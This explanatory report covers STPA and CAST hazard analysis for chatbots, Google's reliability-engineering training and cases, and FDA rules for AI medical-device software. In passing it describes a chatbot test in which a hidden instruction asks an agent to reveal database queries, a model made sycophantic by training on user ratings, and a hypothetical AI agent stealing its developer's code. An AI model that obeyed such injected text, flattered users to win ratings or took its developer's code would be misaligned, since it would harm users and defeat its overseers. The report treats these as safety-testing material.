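In the fourth step, the team explains how each unsafe action could come about. The explanations are called **loss scenarios**. Several different ones could lead the model to offer help once and then drop the subject:

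- The classifier scores each message separately. It raised a flag at eleven o'clock, but the request for letters at one o'clock does not raise another. The service could keep the flag for the whole conversation.
- To save computing time, the app sends the model only the recent part of a long conversation, and the user's disclosure is no longer in it. The app could add a note about the earlier risk.
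- Users gave poor ratings to replies that repeated a phone number. The training team used those ratings as a reward signal, so the model now mentions help only once. The team could exclude ratings from crisis conversations.

No part breaks in any of these scenarios. The first describes the failure that the FMEA table missed, and the third resembles what happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when user ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic.

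Leveson and Thomas also have the analyst look for cases in which a controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, the model might offer help again at one in the morning, but through a helpline that closed at midnight. Or the user might be talking by voice with the phone in a pocket and not see the panel.

The team can use each scenario to decide what to build and what to test. A useful test conversation for the classifier would contain an early disclosure, then two hours of ordinary talk, then a request that looks harmless. Testing with a single message about suicide would never reveal this fault.

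The scenarios can also involve management. One cause Leveson and Thomas list is a controller that receives correct feedback and ignores it. The Model Behavior team's objection to OpenAI's April 2025 update was feedback of this kind.

### Open-ended use and missing probabilities

Any method based on making lists seems unworkable for a general assistant, because people can write anything to it. Aftab's insulin chatbot needed only two facts from the user, so analysts could examine the conversation message by message, but nobody could do that for ChatGPT.

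STPA avoids part of this difficulty because the analyst lists the actions the service can take, which are far fewer than the messages users can write. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, so an assistant with twelve control actions, such as answering, refusing, offering crisis help and suggesting a break, gives the analyst 48 combinations to work through. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe action as "provably complete", but someone still has to think of the contexts in which they occur, such as a parent asking for letters to their children.

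Records of past incidents can help with the contexts. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have. They sorted the risks into ten categories, including bad advice, toxic content, leaks of sensitive information and emotional bonds with the user. The small number of categories suggests that the same kinds of harm recur across varied conversations, but the researchers built the categories to fit those 52 incidents, which came from press reports up to June 2024. The list is a good minimum for an analyst to cover, though it cannot include a kind of harm that no journalist had yet noticed.

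STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that failure rates make sense only for parts that fail at random, as a valve might, and that software and people don't behave that way. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its replies vary from one run to the next. A company can therefore measure how often bad replies appear in a set of test conversations, as OpenAI did for self-harm before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But the result applies only to those conversations, and a harsher set would have produced a higher rate.

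Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. The argument is stronger for a catastrophe that has never happened than for a widely used chatbot, whose maker can count bad replies after release. Managers who face forty loss scenarios and can fix ten this month need to know roughly how common each one is. STPA doesn't provide those frequencies, but managers can use it to decide which conversations to write and measure.

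### From analysis to tests: a banking chatbot

Google, which also trains its engineers in STPA, has applied the method to a chatbot that can spend a customer's money. Yury Niño, a Google engineer, described the case in the company's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (March 2026). STAMP is the accident theory behind STPA. Chaos engineering deliberately disturbs a service, for example by slowing down a connection, to see whether it keeps working. Engineers normally choose disturbances that test reliability, but Niño used STPA to choose ones that test safety.

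In the control structure, a program called the integration layer works out what the customer wants and calls the conversational agent, which acts on the bank's systems and reports back. One unsafe control action is making a payment without the customer's confirmation. In a test for this, the customer types that they will buy a $2,000 laptop if they save $500 this month. The chatbot passes if it treats this as a remark about the future and fails if $2,000 leaves the account. The chatbot can fail without anything breaking, so a conventional chaos experiment would be unlikely to include this test.

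Niño designed two further tests. In one, the agent's input contains a hidden instruction to reveal recent database queries. In the other, engineers add a five-second delay to the connection with the bank while many customers make requests at once.

The analysis is less strict than Leveson and Thomas's rules require. Niño's three hazards (a privacy breach, a financial loss and a loss of service) are closer to losses, and each description already assumes a particular cause. The financial hazard, for instance, assumes that the model gives a confident but wrong answer. A hazard written as a state might be "the bank is carrying out a payment that the customer has not authorised", which would also cover a customer who sees an error message, tries again and pays twice. The delay test could cause this double payment, but the failure it specifies is an error message with no payment made.

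The case shows how a software team can get from an unsafe control action to a test in a few lines. Google published the designs of these tests without results, so the case doesn't show how many faults such tests find.

### What trials on AI systems found

Leveson and Thomas make a strong claim for their method. They write that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. On AI products, the closest thing to a direct comparison is the 2023 work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators that artists use. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then analysed three stages of the product's life:

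| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, on top of the workshops and interviews. The two methods found the same number of problems with similar effort, so the study offers little support for the claim that STPA finds many more problems with less effort. The problems they found differed somewhat. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so that the product would serve those groups worse. STPA also found possible coordination failures, such as the safety team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

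That finding matters for chatbots because a company's own deadlines can create a hazard that no test of the model would reveal. However, the comparison is weak evidence. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could carry over into the next. The researchers called their lists incomplete, and they could check them only against published work, not later failures of a real product.

A year later, in *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried to make STPA usable by people with no safety training. They drew nine control diagrams across three cases: a program that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and an image generator for storyboards. A common problem was missing feedback between teams. For instance, model developers often use data that another group prepared, and have no way to report faults to that group.

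The same infection warning software can play different roles in a hazard analysis, depending on how a hospital uses it. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls what they do, and the analyst has to ask what happens when it calls for the wrong action. This distinction also applies to a chatbot's crisis classifier, which might only advise the model or might take over the conversation.

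The researchers turned their experience into a written guideline and tried a draft on four graduate students. The trial helped them clarify the wording, but it was too small to show whether beginners who follow the guideline find the hazards an expert would.

Both studies acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, who decides where the system ends and which losses count. In the suicide example, a team that leaves out L2 will not identify H3, and may approve automatic calls to the police without considering how they could affect a user's privacy. Someone who has answered calls on a crisis line might immediately recognise the danger in the request for letters, which a programmer might see as only a writing task. Neither study had independent analysts repeat the same analysis, so they don't show how closely two competent teams would agree. A company could test this cheaply by having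 two groups analyse one feature separately and compare their lists. STPA lists are easier to compare than brainstormed ones because every entry traces back to a hazard and a loss, and a reviewer can see what is missing.

Another limitation, according to the 2024 study, is that people do not relate to each other only through commands and feedback. The same is true of long conversations with a chatbot, where the user's despair influences the tone of the model's replies and those replies influence the user's mood, so it is hard to say who is controlling whom. Leveson and Thomas answer that mistakes about the direction of control rarely matter, because a problem the analyst misses among the control actions will appear again among the feedback. That may be true of a single wrong reply, but a slow drift over two hundred messages has no single control action for the analyst to examine.

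By 2025, AI companies had published little evidence that they used such methods. Mylius examined the leading developers' safety frameworks and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Some companies may do more than they publish. Mylius also applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI agent steals code from its developer, and found both technical causes and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure that delays a shutdown. This was one person's analysis of a hypothetical system, and Mylius recommends that companies assign one or two people to pilot the method on a real one.

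The usual objection to hazard analysis is the time it takes, and developers have told interviewers that it does not fit the speed at which they work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce the effort by having a language model do much of the listing. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they used GPT-4o to help identify 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers then used it, under human supervision, to merge similar hazards, which left 50.

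Fifty is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and the researchers say the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They also warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that people without safety training may do a shallower analysis. They did not compare the list with an expert's, so its quality is unknown. Newer models would probably write a better one, but even with a longer or better list, developers would still have to decide what to work on.

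The method was more useful when the researchers applied it to their own proposals. They had suggested a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but in the later steps of STPA they found that the dashboard would achieve nothing unless somebody looked at it. So they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check on the person responsible.

People still chose which hazards to pursue. The list of 50 included "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which could get a hiker killed. For their demonstration, the researchers instead designed controls for poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent.

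## How Google taught hazard analysis to software engineers

Google is the best-documented case of a web company learning a safety method. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Maps and Gmail running, first used STPA, a hazard analysis method, in 2020 (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, *STPA for Software Systems*, 2025). They began teaching it to colleagues in 2021 and have since published their findings and accounts of the courses that didn't work.

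### Why the reliability engineers wanted another method

Error budgets don't help when even one failure, such as a leak of private data, is unacceptable. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer who came to Google after 23 years at Microsoft, describes this problem in a July 2025 episode of the Google SRE Prodcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Ben Treynor Sloss, who invented SRE, had asked him how Google could keep its balance between reliability and innovation "without the loss".

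Postmortems did not solve this either. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, Treynor Sloss and Tim Falzone, another Google engineer, explained that a postmortem teaches a team little about failures that have never happened. They added that the better Google's engineers are at preventing outages, the fewer outages they have to learn from.

The article also criticises how Google's postmortems explain outages. A typical postmortem traces a chain of events back to a "root cause", but its writers have to choose where the chain starts. If a maintenance program takes thousands of servers offline, they could blame a bug in the program, a loose limit on how many servers it could touch, or the decision to automate the job. The team then fixes the cause it chose and may not fix the others.

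### The quota outage

Treynor Sloss and Falzone illustrate STPA with an outage that they date to 2021. Google sets a quota on the computing resources each internal service may use. A program called the quota rightsizer tracks each service's usage and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota allows.

Suppose a service has a quota of 1,000 servers and uses 900. If the monitoring system wrongly reports that the service uses 90, the rightsizer will work as designed and cut the quota to about 90, leaving the service with a tenth of the servers it needs.

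Something similar happened to a critical service in Google's infrastructure. The calculation of the service's usage combined figures from several data collectors, and engineers understood it less well than the rule for adjusting quotas. The calculation produced a figure that was much too low, so the rightsizer scheduled a large cut to the service's quota.

The designers foresaw that a cut might be a mistake, so the rightsizer delayed it for several weeks to give someone time to intervene. But it never notified anyone, and when the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a major outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage, gives the delay as 30 days, and adds that there were warning signs but no engineer was monitoring them.

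In STPA's terms, the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the loss. Google had plenty of time to prevent the outage, and one message to the right team might have been enough.

A public outage in December 2020 followed the same course. It took down Gmail and YouTube, as Bergen and Grant reported in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (2020). According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, engineers had begun moving the service that identifies users to a new quota system that October. Leftover parts of the old system reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google's checks against mistaken cuts did not cover a service with zero reported load. The two accounts may describe the same event, but the engineers' article gives a different year and does not mention Gmail or YouTube.

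The quota example illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have predicted the outage, because engineers can trace an outage with almost any method once they know how it happened. Treynor Sloss and Falzone write that Google has used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. That would be better evidence, but they do not name the systems.

### What went wrong in the classroom

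Garrett Holthaus, a technical writer who develops Google's STPA training, is frank about its failures. The first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Google followed it with sessions that used existing teaching materials, whose examples were physical systems such as the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. The engineers found these examples interesting, but a typical response was "I don't see how it applies to my pure software system."

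The trainers then tried teaching a single step, drawing the control structure, in a two-day course, but even that was too much. Participants had trouble deciding how much detail to leave out, a skill that takes practice and expert guidance. Each of the seven participants modelled a different system, so the instructors had to learn seven complex systems before they could give useful feedback. The course also stopped before the steps in which engineers use the diagram to find flaws, which made it less compelling.

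Google then held one-hour classes on each step of STPA. Each class introduced the step with an example from outside Google and then applied it to a real Google system. Engineers responded especially well to examples of missing feedback. Holthaus has found that most developers think carefully about how a program acts, but spend much less time on how it checks whether its information is right.

They also liked the prospect of a shorter search. Software engineers usually draw diagrams of how data moves between programs, and even a simple one may have 33 boxes joined by many arrows. A control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. One had only four, and the team immediately saw that a controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

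Encouraged by this, Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus thinks the rest could not spare three days. Those who came enjoyed it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems.

The engineers' failure to use STPA after the course is more worrying than the low attendance. A shorter course could make it easier for busy engineers to attend, but these engineers had already spent three days in training, liked what they learned, and then carried on as before. Holthaus suspects that starting alone was intimidating. Another possible reason is that nobody required them to do a hazard analysis. An exhausted error budget stops releases at Google, but none of the company's accounts of STPA describes a release that had to wait for a hazard analysis.

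### How Google changed the training and the method

Google responded to the poor attendance with 30- and 60-minute tutorials built on its own examples. Each ends by advertising the workshop, so that the most motivated people sign up. To get more engineers to use STPA afterwards, the trainers began building a self-paced version with short videos, homework and templates. Engineers watch a video about one step and immediately try it on their own system. An expert joins once much of the groundwork is done. Holthaus hopes that some of these engineers will become experts and promote the method in their teams, but gives no results for the new course.

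The trainers also now use a better example in their public workshops, an engineer's decision to roll back a faulty release, which is familiar to anyone who runs a web service. Participants first ask when a rollback would be unsafe. It might restore a version with a security hole, or one that no longer works with the current database. They then ask why an engineer who can see errors might not roll back. In one scenario, two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts, and each thinks the other is on duty. In another, the old version cannot restart because engineers have switched off a service it depends on.

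The exercise would suit a chatbot company too. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 was an unsafe rollback of the first kind, because it returned users to a version that was also sycophantic.

Experts still do much of the hazard analysis. According to the announcement for *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), Ruben Barroso applied STPA and CAST to "dozens" of critical internal systems over five years. A company without such an expert would find it harder to copy Google.

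Google also shortened the method. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer for Google Maps, told the Google SRE Prodcast that teams usually complete about 20% of an analysis, mostly because they have found so many problems by then. Snover contrasts this with the approach taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where STPA originated. Engineers designing a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario, but Snover says this does not work for commercial software. Klein's team instead ranks scenarios by the number of ways they can occur and, above all, by how much they would cost to prevent.

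This compromise is sensible for a map but riskier for a chatbot. A team that starts with the cheapest fixes could leave a deadly problem in place because it is expensive to repair. Stopping at 20% also gives up much of the completeness that Leveson and Thomas claim for STPA, because the team does not know what it would have found in the rest. A chatbot team with little time could start by fully analysing the control actions that might lead to a death.

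### Road closures on Google Maps

Google's most detailed published case concerns a program that takes reports of road closures from an outside supplier and adds them to Google Maps. Reviewers had approved the design, but the team had not yet built the program. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it. They found three flaws in that time and asked for another session. In the end, five engineers spent a combined 27 hours (26 in some of Google's accounts) finding and fixing seven flaws. Fixing them was quick because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

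One of the flaws was in how the program detected new closures. The supplier regularly sent a file listing every closed road. The program compared each file with the previous one and acted only on the differences. Klein and colleagues show what could go wrong:

| File | Roads listed as closed | Change since the previous file | What the program does | Roads closed on Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
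| 1 | I-95, 14th St | None | Nothing | I-95, 14th St |
| 2 | I-95, 14th St, 25th St | 25th St added | Tries to close 25th St, but the request fails | I-95, 14th St |
| 3 | 14th St, 25th St | I-95 removed | Reopens I-95 | 14th St |

After the third file, 25th Street is closed in reality but open on the map. The program will never try again to add the closure, because 25th Street appears in both of the files it compares. Google Maps could then direct drivers into a parade. The design relied on the previous file matching the map. If the program compared each new file with the map itself, it would detect the missing closure and try again.

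Klein and colleagues write that "No component failed" in this case, but that is debatable, because the trouble starts when a request to close 25th Street fails. An engineer using FMEA would probably list that failure and ask what happened next, and might then find the same flaw. The case shows that STPA can find a serious problem in an approved design, but it doesn't show that an older method would have missed it.

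The team says in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) that the analysis prevented a major outage for every user in a region. The presentation also estimates that the flaws would otherwise have led to weeks or months of work, either in testing or after launch. So testing might have caught some of them before they affected any driver, though with more work.

### The misnamed cities

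Google also uses CAST, the companion method to STPA, to investigate past incidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) compares a CAST analysis and an ordinary postmortem of the same incident. Google Maps had imported city names from a US Census dataset, and cities in six states appeared under the wrong names. Google learned of the problem from users.

The ordinary review identified two root causes. The evaluation tool was inadequate, and the staff who checked the data had chosen a poor sample of states. Even a random sample of five states would have missed all six faulty ones about half the time.

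Barroso used CAST to examine why each group's actions had made sense to the people involved. The program managers believed that the data was equally good in every state, so a sample seemed sufficient. They had never imported city names from this source and did not know that the tool's default checks were unsuitable for those names. During the repair, engineers started an automatic rollback while program managers corrected names by hand, and the two sets of fixes conflicted. Responsibility for the repair had become unclear as the teams changed.

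Barroso also found a longer-term cause in the growth of the datasets over the years, which had gradually weakened the evaluation, the tools and the incident response. The ordinary review had identified the conflicting fixes, but its improvement plan covered only tools and evaluation, while the CAST plan also covered incident response.

Barroso rates the lessons and recommendations from CAST far above those of the ordinary review. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one incident and is not quite fair, because the CAST analysis came second and could build on the first. A skilled postmortem writer might ask the same questions about people's beliefs, but CAST makes them a routine part of the investigation.

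*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, October 2026), Google's standard account of the profession, now covers CAST and STPA in a chapter on safety engineering. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The first edition taught many engineers outside Google about error budgets and postmortems, so the new chapter may reach far more people than Google's courses have.

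### Hundreds of scenarios for weeks of work

Treynor Sloss and Falzone make the largest claim for STPA at Google. They write that engineers have used it to analyse some of the company's most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to a loss. They describe the effort required, "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", as relatively small.

The number is hard to interpret because the article does not report how many analyses were done or how many scenarios were likely enough to matter. STPA is designed to produce many scenarios, and a long list can still omit the one that causes the next outage.

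Google also has no comparison group. An ordinary review had missed the seven flaws in the road closure design, which is some evidence for STPA. But five engineers would probably find something in almost any approved design if they spent another 27 hours on it. Google could give two groups the same design and the same number of hours, have only one group use STPA, and compare the flaws they find. Google runs thousands of A/B tests a year and should find this easy, though it would need to use several designs to be confident in the result.

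*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), by researchers at Iowa State University, is less positive about the cost. It calls STPA labour-intensive and says that its cost, rather than its value, is what mainly limits its use. Both descriptions could be accurate. Google's teams do only part of the analysis and can call on specialists the company has already trained, while another company would first have to pay for that training.

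The people who describe Google's results also promote the method. In the abstract for *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) offers to help listeners become "a 1000x engineer". Treynor Sloss and Falzone write that Google's reliability engineers have "embraced" the theory behind STPA, while Google's web page on the subject uses the more cautious phrase "is exploring". The results may still be accurate, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

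The most promising evidence is a brief remark by Thomas and colleagues that analysts have several times used STPA to identify a critical flaw weeks before it caused a major outage. An accurate prediction is much stronger evidence than a list of scenarios, and Google could let outsiders check these predictions by publishing the dated analyses. Finding the flaws early did not prevent the outages, so Google had either not finished the repairs or not started them.

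### Harm to people who use Google's chatbots

Google has not published an STPA or CAST analysis of harm to users of Gemini, its own chatbot. Google's list of its publications on the two methods covers outages, map errors and training. Yury Niño analysed a client's banking chatbot, and none of the tests concerned a user's health.

The closest work on generative AI is the 2023 study of image generators by Rismani and colleagues. Four of its six authors worked at Google Research, but the study does not show that Google's product teams use STPA.

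An exercise in Google's March 2026 workshop materials has a small version of the same gap. It lists four losses, including "Injury or loss of life", but none of its hazards leads to that one. This omission is understandable in a lesson about web servers, but in an analysis of a chatbot it would mean that nobody had yet looked for ways the product could injure or kill someone.

OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes lawsuits over the suicide of a Gemini user in Florida, and the mental health safeguards that followed. Google assesses its AI models for harm before release, and some of its staff may use STPA on Gemini without publishing the results.

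If Google extends the training to its chatbot teams, it will probably need new examples again. Engineers who ran web services could not see what a crashed spacecraft had to do with their work, and people who decide how Gemini should answer a suicidal user may likewise see no connection to a server quota. A worked analysis of one difficult conversation would be a better first example.

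## What medical device rules require of software teams

Google's engineers could take a three-day course in hazard analysis and then carry on as before, but a company whose software counts as a medical device has to manage risk, document how it builds the software, investigate complaints, and often get a regulator's permission before it changes the product.

Four documents cover most of this work for an AI product sold in the United States:

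| Document | What it covers | Version in force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Managing risk | 2019 edition |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining software | 2006 edition, amended in 2015 |
| ISO 13485 | The company's quality management system | 2016 edition |
| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | Planned updates to AI devices | August 2025 |

A **quality management system** is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) made ISO 13485 part of US law on 2 February 2026 and now specifically requires risk management. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 are voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognises both, and most companies follow them to avoid having to persuade the agency another way.

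IEC 62304 dates from 2006, and its second edition is late. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its draft and might not publish the new edition until 2029. That edition would cover health software in general, including fitness apps, so it could affect consumer companies that don't make medical devices.

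### Managing the risk of one update

The insulin chatbot that Aftab analysed was a research project. Suppose a company sells a similar, FDA-authorised chatbot to pregnant women with diabetes. A language model extracts the user's weight from her messages, and a fixed formula calculates her dose. The company wants to switch to a newer model that handles long, rambling messages better. The product and its numbers are fictional.

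ISO 14971 first requires the team to identify what could go wrong in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as circumstances that expose someone to a hazard. The second term is closer to what Leveson and Thomas mean by a hazard. Here, the hazardous situation is that a user has received a dose calculated from the wrong weight. The team finds a new way this could happen, because the newer model uses more of the conversation. If a user who weighs 70 kilograms mentions that her husband weighs 95, the model may use his weight and calculate a dose 36% too high for her.

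Next, the team estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose users ask for a million doses a year and the new model misreads 1 weight in 2,000, causing 500 errors. The chatbot repeats the weight back, and users notice nine errors in ten, so 50 wrong doses remain. If 1 in 20 of those causes a serious injury, the update will cause 2.5 serious injuries a year.

The old model misread weights just as often, but it usually produced impossible figures, such as 700 kilograms, which the software rejected. Comparing the two models' error rates would therefore not show that the new one is more dangerous.

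The team then compares the estimate with a limit the company set in advance. ISO 14971 requires such criteria but does not supply the numbers. If this company accepts at most one serious injury per million doses, it has to reduce the risk.

The standard ranks three ways to reduce risk: a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and instructions. A box in which users type their weight would be a safer design because it takes the language model out of the calculation, but many of these users talk to the chatbot by voice. The team therefore adds a protective measure, in which the chatbot asks the user to confirm the weight again if it differs from the last one on record by more than 5%. If that catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors, 5 wrong doses get through and the estimate falls to 0.25 serious injuries a year.

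The team also has to check whether the new measure creates risks of its own. For example, a woman whose weight really has changed might tire of the questions and skip a dose. Finally, the team judges whether the product's benefits outweigh all the remaining risks, and plans how to monitor the product in use, because some of the figures are guesses. The team can measure how often the model misreads a weight, but it may have little evidence for its estimate that users notice nine errors in ten.

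### Safety classes and software records

IEC 62304 puts software into one of three classes according to the worst harm it could contribute to. MathWorks, which sells tools for engineers, lists the development steps that each class requires:

| Class | Possible harm | Required steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Planning, requirements, system testing, release |
| B | Non-serious injury | The steps for class A, plus architecture, building and checking each unit, and integration testing |
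| C | Death or serious injury | The steps for class B, plus a detailed design |

When choosing the class, the team has to assume that the software will fail. The insulin chatbot is therefore in class C even if it rarely fails, because too much insulin can kill.

A team can assign parts of a product to different classes if it keeps them properly separate. In a conventional app, recipe suggestions might be class A while the dose calculator is class C. Separation is harder if one language model does both jobs, because further training to improve its recipes may also change how it reads weights.

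For each update, the team records why it wants the change, what the change could affect, which requirements change and which tests the team repeated. It also records the exact version of everything in the release, which for a chatbot should include the system prompt as well as the model. If a user is injured six months later, the company can rebuild the version that user had.

Many companies use a language model supplied by another company. IEC 62304 calls such components "software of unknown provenance". The team has to specify what it needs the component to do, record its version, and check any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. The team can't do this if the supplier changes the model without notice, so the device maker needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version.

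The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software, so following the standard does not show that a product works for patients.

### Getting permission for changes in advance

A US device maker generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every month could spend much of its time applying. A **predetermined change control plan** lets it obtain permission for a series of changes at once. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts, which for the insulin chatbot might look like this:

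| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Replace the language model that reads weights; tighten the checks on those weights |
| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Test each new model on 40,000 English and 40,000 Spanish messages; release it only if it misreads no more than 20 in each language |
| Assessment of their impact | A new model may make different kinds of error; repeating the weight back and comparing it with the last one limit the harm |

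The company applies this plan to its update. The old model misread 20 messages in each language. The new one misreads 8 in English and 31 in Spanish. That is 39 errors in total against the old model's 40, so a web team might release it. The company can't release it under the plan, because the model failed in Spanish. It can keep the old model, retrain the new one and test it on fresh messages, or apply to the FDA for a separate authorisation.

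The FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on plans for all kinds of medical device, explains how to handle each change. The company first checks whether the plan describes the change, and then whether the company has followed the plan's method. If both are true, it releases the change and files a record. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply and will probably require a new application.

The FDA wants plans to contain only a few specific changes, all within the product's intended use. "Improve the model's answers" would be too vague, and a company could not use a plan to turn an insulin calculator into a general health adviser. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA warned that departing from an authorised plan would generally put the product in breach of device law, and that the agency could seize the product or seek an injunction.

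A plan is compatible with a staged rollout and a quick rollback. But this company has to show that a new version works before the first patient uses it, whereas a web team finds out by giving it to 5% of its users.

Such plans suit a task with a right answer, like reading a weight. A pass mark for open-ended conversation is much harder to write, and regulators have not decided how to handle this. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess devices that use generative AI, before and after release.

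### Complaints

Suppose a user writes after the update that her dose seemed too high. *Control of records*, a section of the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires the company to keep a record of how it reviewed and investigated any complaint about a possible failure to meet the product's specifications. When the company investigates, it must record the product's name and identifier, the date, the user's name and contact details, the nature of the complaint, any correction and any reply. If it has already investigated a similar complaint, it can skip the investigation but must record why.

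Consumer chatbot teams collect far more feedback than this but keep less of what an investigator needs. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked a reply, but not what happened to her afterwards. Users may also complain in the conversation, with messages such as "that dose made me ill". ISO 13485 counts electronic messages that allege a safety problem as complaints, so a device maker with a chatbot would probably have to search its conversations for them.

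The team also uses complaints to update its risk estimate. If the company estimated 5 wrong doses a year and 20 women report them in the first month, the estimate was far too low, and the team has to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

### A heart monitor on a consumer watch

The Apple Watch shows what a consumer technology company has to build to get through this process. In September 2018 the FDA authorised its ECG app, which records the heart's electrical activity while the wearer touches a button on the watch. The app looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Apple used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A company whose product closely resembles one already on sale can use the 510(k) route instead.

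A De Novo authorisation also sets conditions, known as special controls, for later products of the same kind. For heart-rhythm apps like Apple's, a company has to:

- carry out a hazard analysis and test the software
- test the detection program on recordings that experts have already classified
- run a clinical study under realistic conditions
- show that people can use the app from its instructions alone, understand the result, and know when to see a doctor
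- tell users when the app may perform poorly

Apple's clinical study had about 600 participants. The app correctly identified 98.3% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation and 99.6% of those with a normal rhythm, not counting recordings it could not classify.

Even such an accurate app produces many false alarms. If a million people take a reading and 1% of them have atrial fibrillation, the app will detect 9,830 of the 10,000 cases. It will also raise 3,960 false alarms among the other 990,000 people, so nearly three alarms in ten will be wrong. It therefore matters whether users understand the result, and testing accuracy alone would not reveal whether they do.

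Apple limited the work by keeping the medical product small. The FDA authorised the app, not the watch, and the app can give only a handful of results. Apple later extended the app to faster heart rates, up to 150 beats a minute, and obtained another clearance in 2020. The rules did not keep a web-style company out of the market, but they slowed changes to this feature. A general chatbot has no similarly small part that a company could separate from the rest.

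### The precertification pilot

Apple was also helping the FDA test a different approach. The agency normally reviews one product at a time. In 2017 it began to examine whether it could evaluate a software company once and then review that company's products less extensively, or in some cases not at all.

*Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (Mezher, 2018) lists the nine companies that took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The number was limited to nine because US law requires an agency to get special approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more organisations.

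At a workshop in January 2018, representatives of Apple and Roche welcomed the attempt to design rules for software, but said it was hard to separate out existing requirements, such as a quality system and a design history file.

The FDA appraised companies on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. The appraisals lasted three or four days, according to the FDA's 2019 update on the pilot. The agency's team included experts in software, clinical practice, product review, compliance and business. The team followed real products through development and asked staff to show how measurements affected their decisions.

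The FDA concluded in its final report that these measurements told it more than the companies' written procedures did. From the appraisals, a workshop, public comments and published research, it gathered about 250 indicators in nine categories:

- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and how consistently people use the product
- regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work
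- releases
- rollbacks
- services
- security

Web companies already track many of these indicators, which made the approach attractive. But many of the indicators overlapped, and companies defined and calculated them differently. For example, a company that counts every reversed setting as a rollback will look less stable than one that counts only the withdrawal of a whole release, even if it is safer.

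The FDA also tested the new kind of review on products it had already assessed. Experienced reviewers received a shortened application and a mock appraisal of the company, and generally reported that they could reach a decision. The test was weak because the FDA had compiled the mock appraisal from site visits and public comments, and did not report in its update how often the reviewers' decisions matched the original ones.

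The test also showed that reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that a company was precertified or a detailed report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, pointed out that a detailed report might be as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

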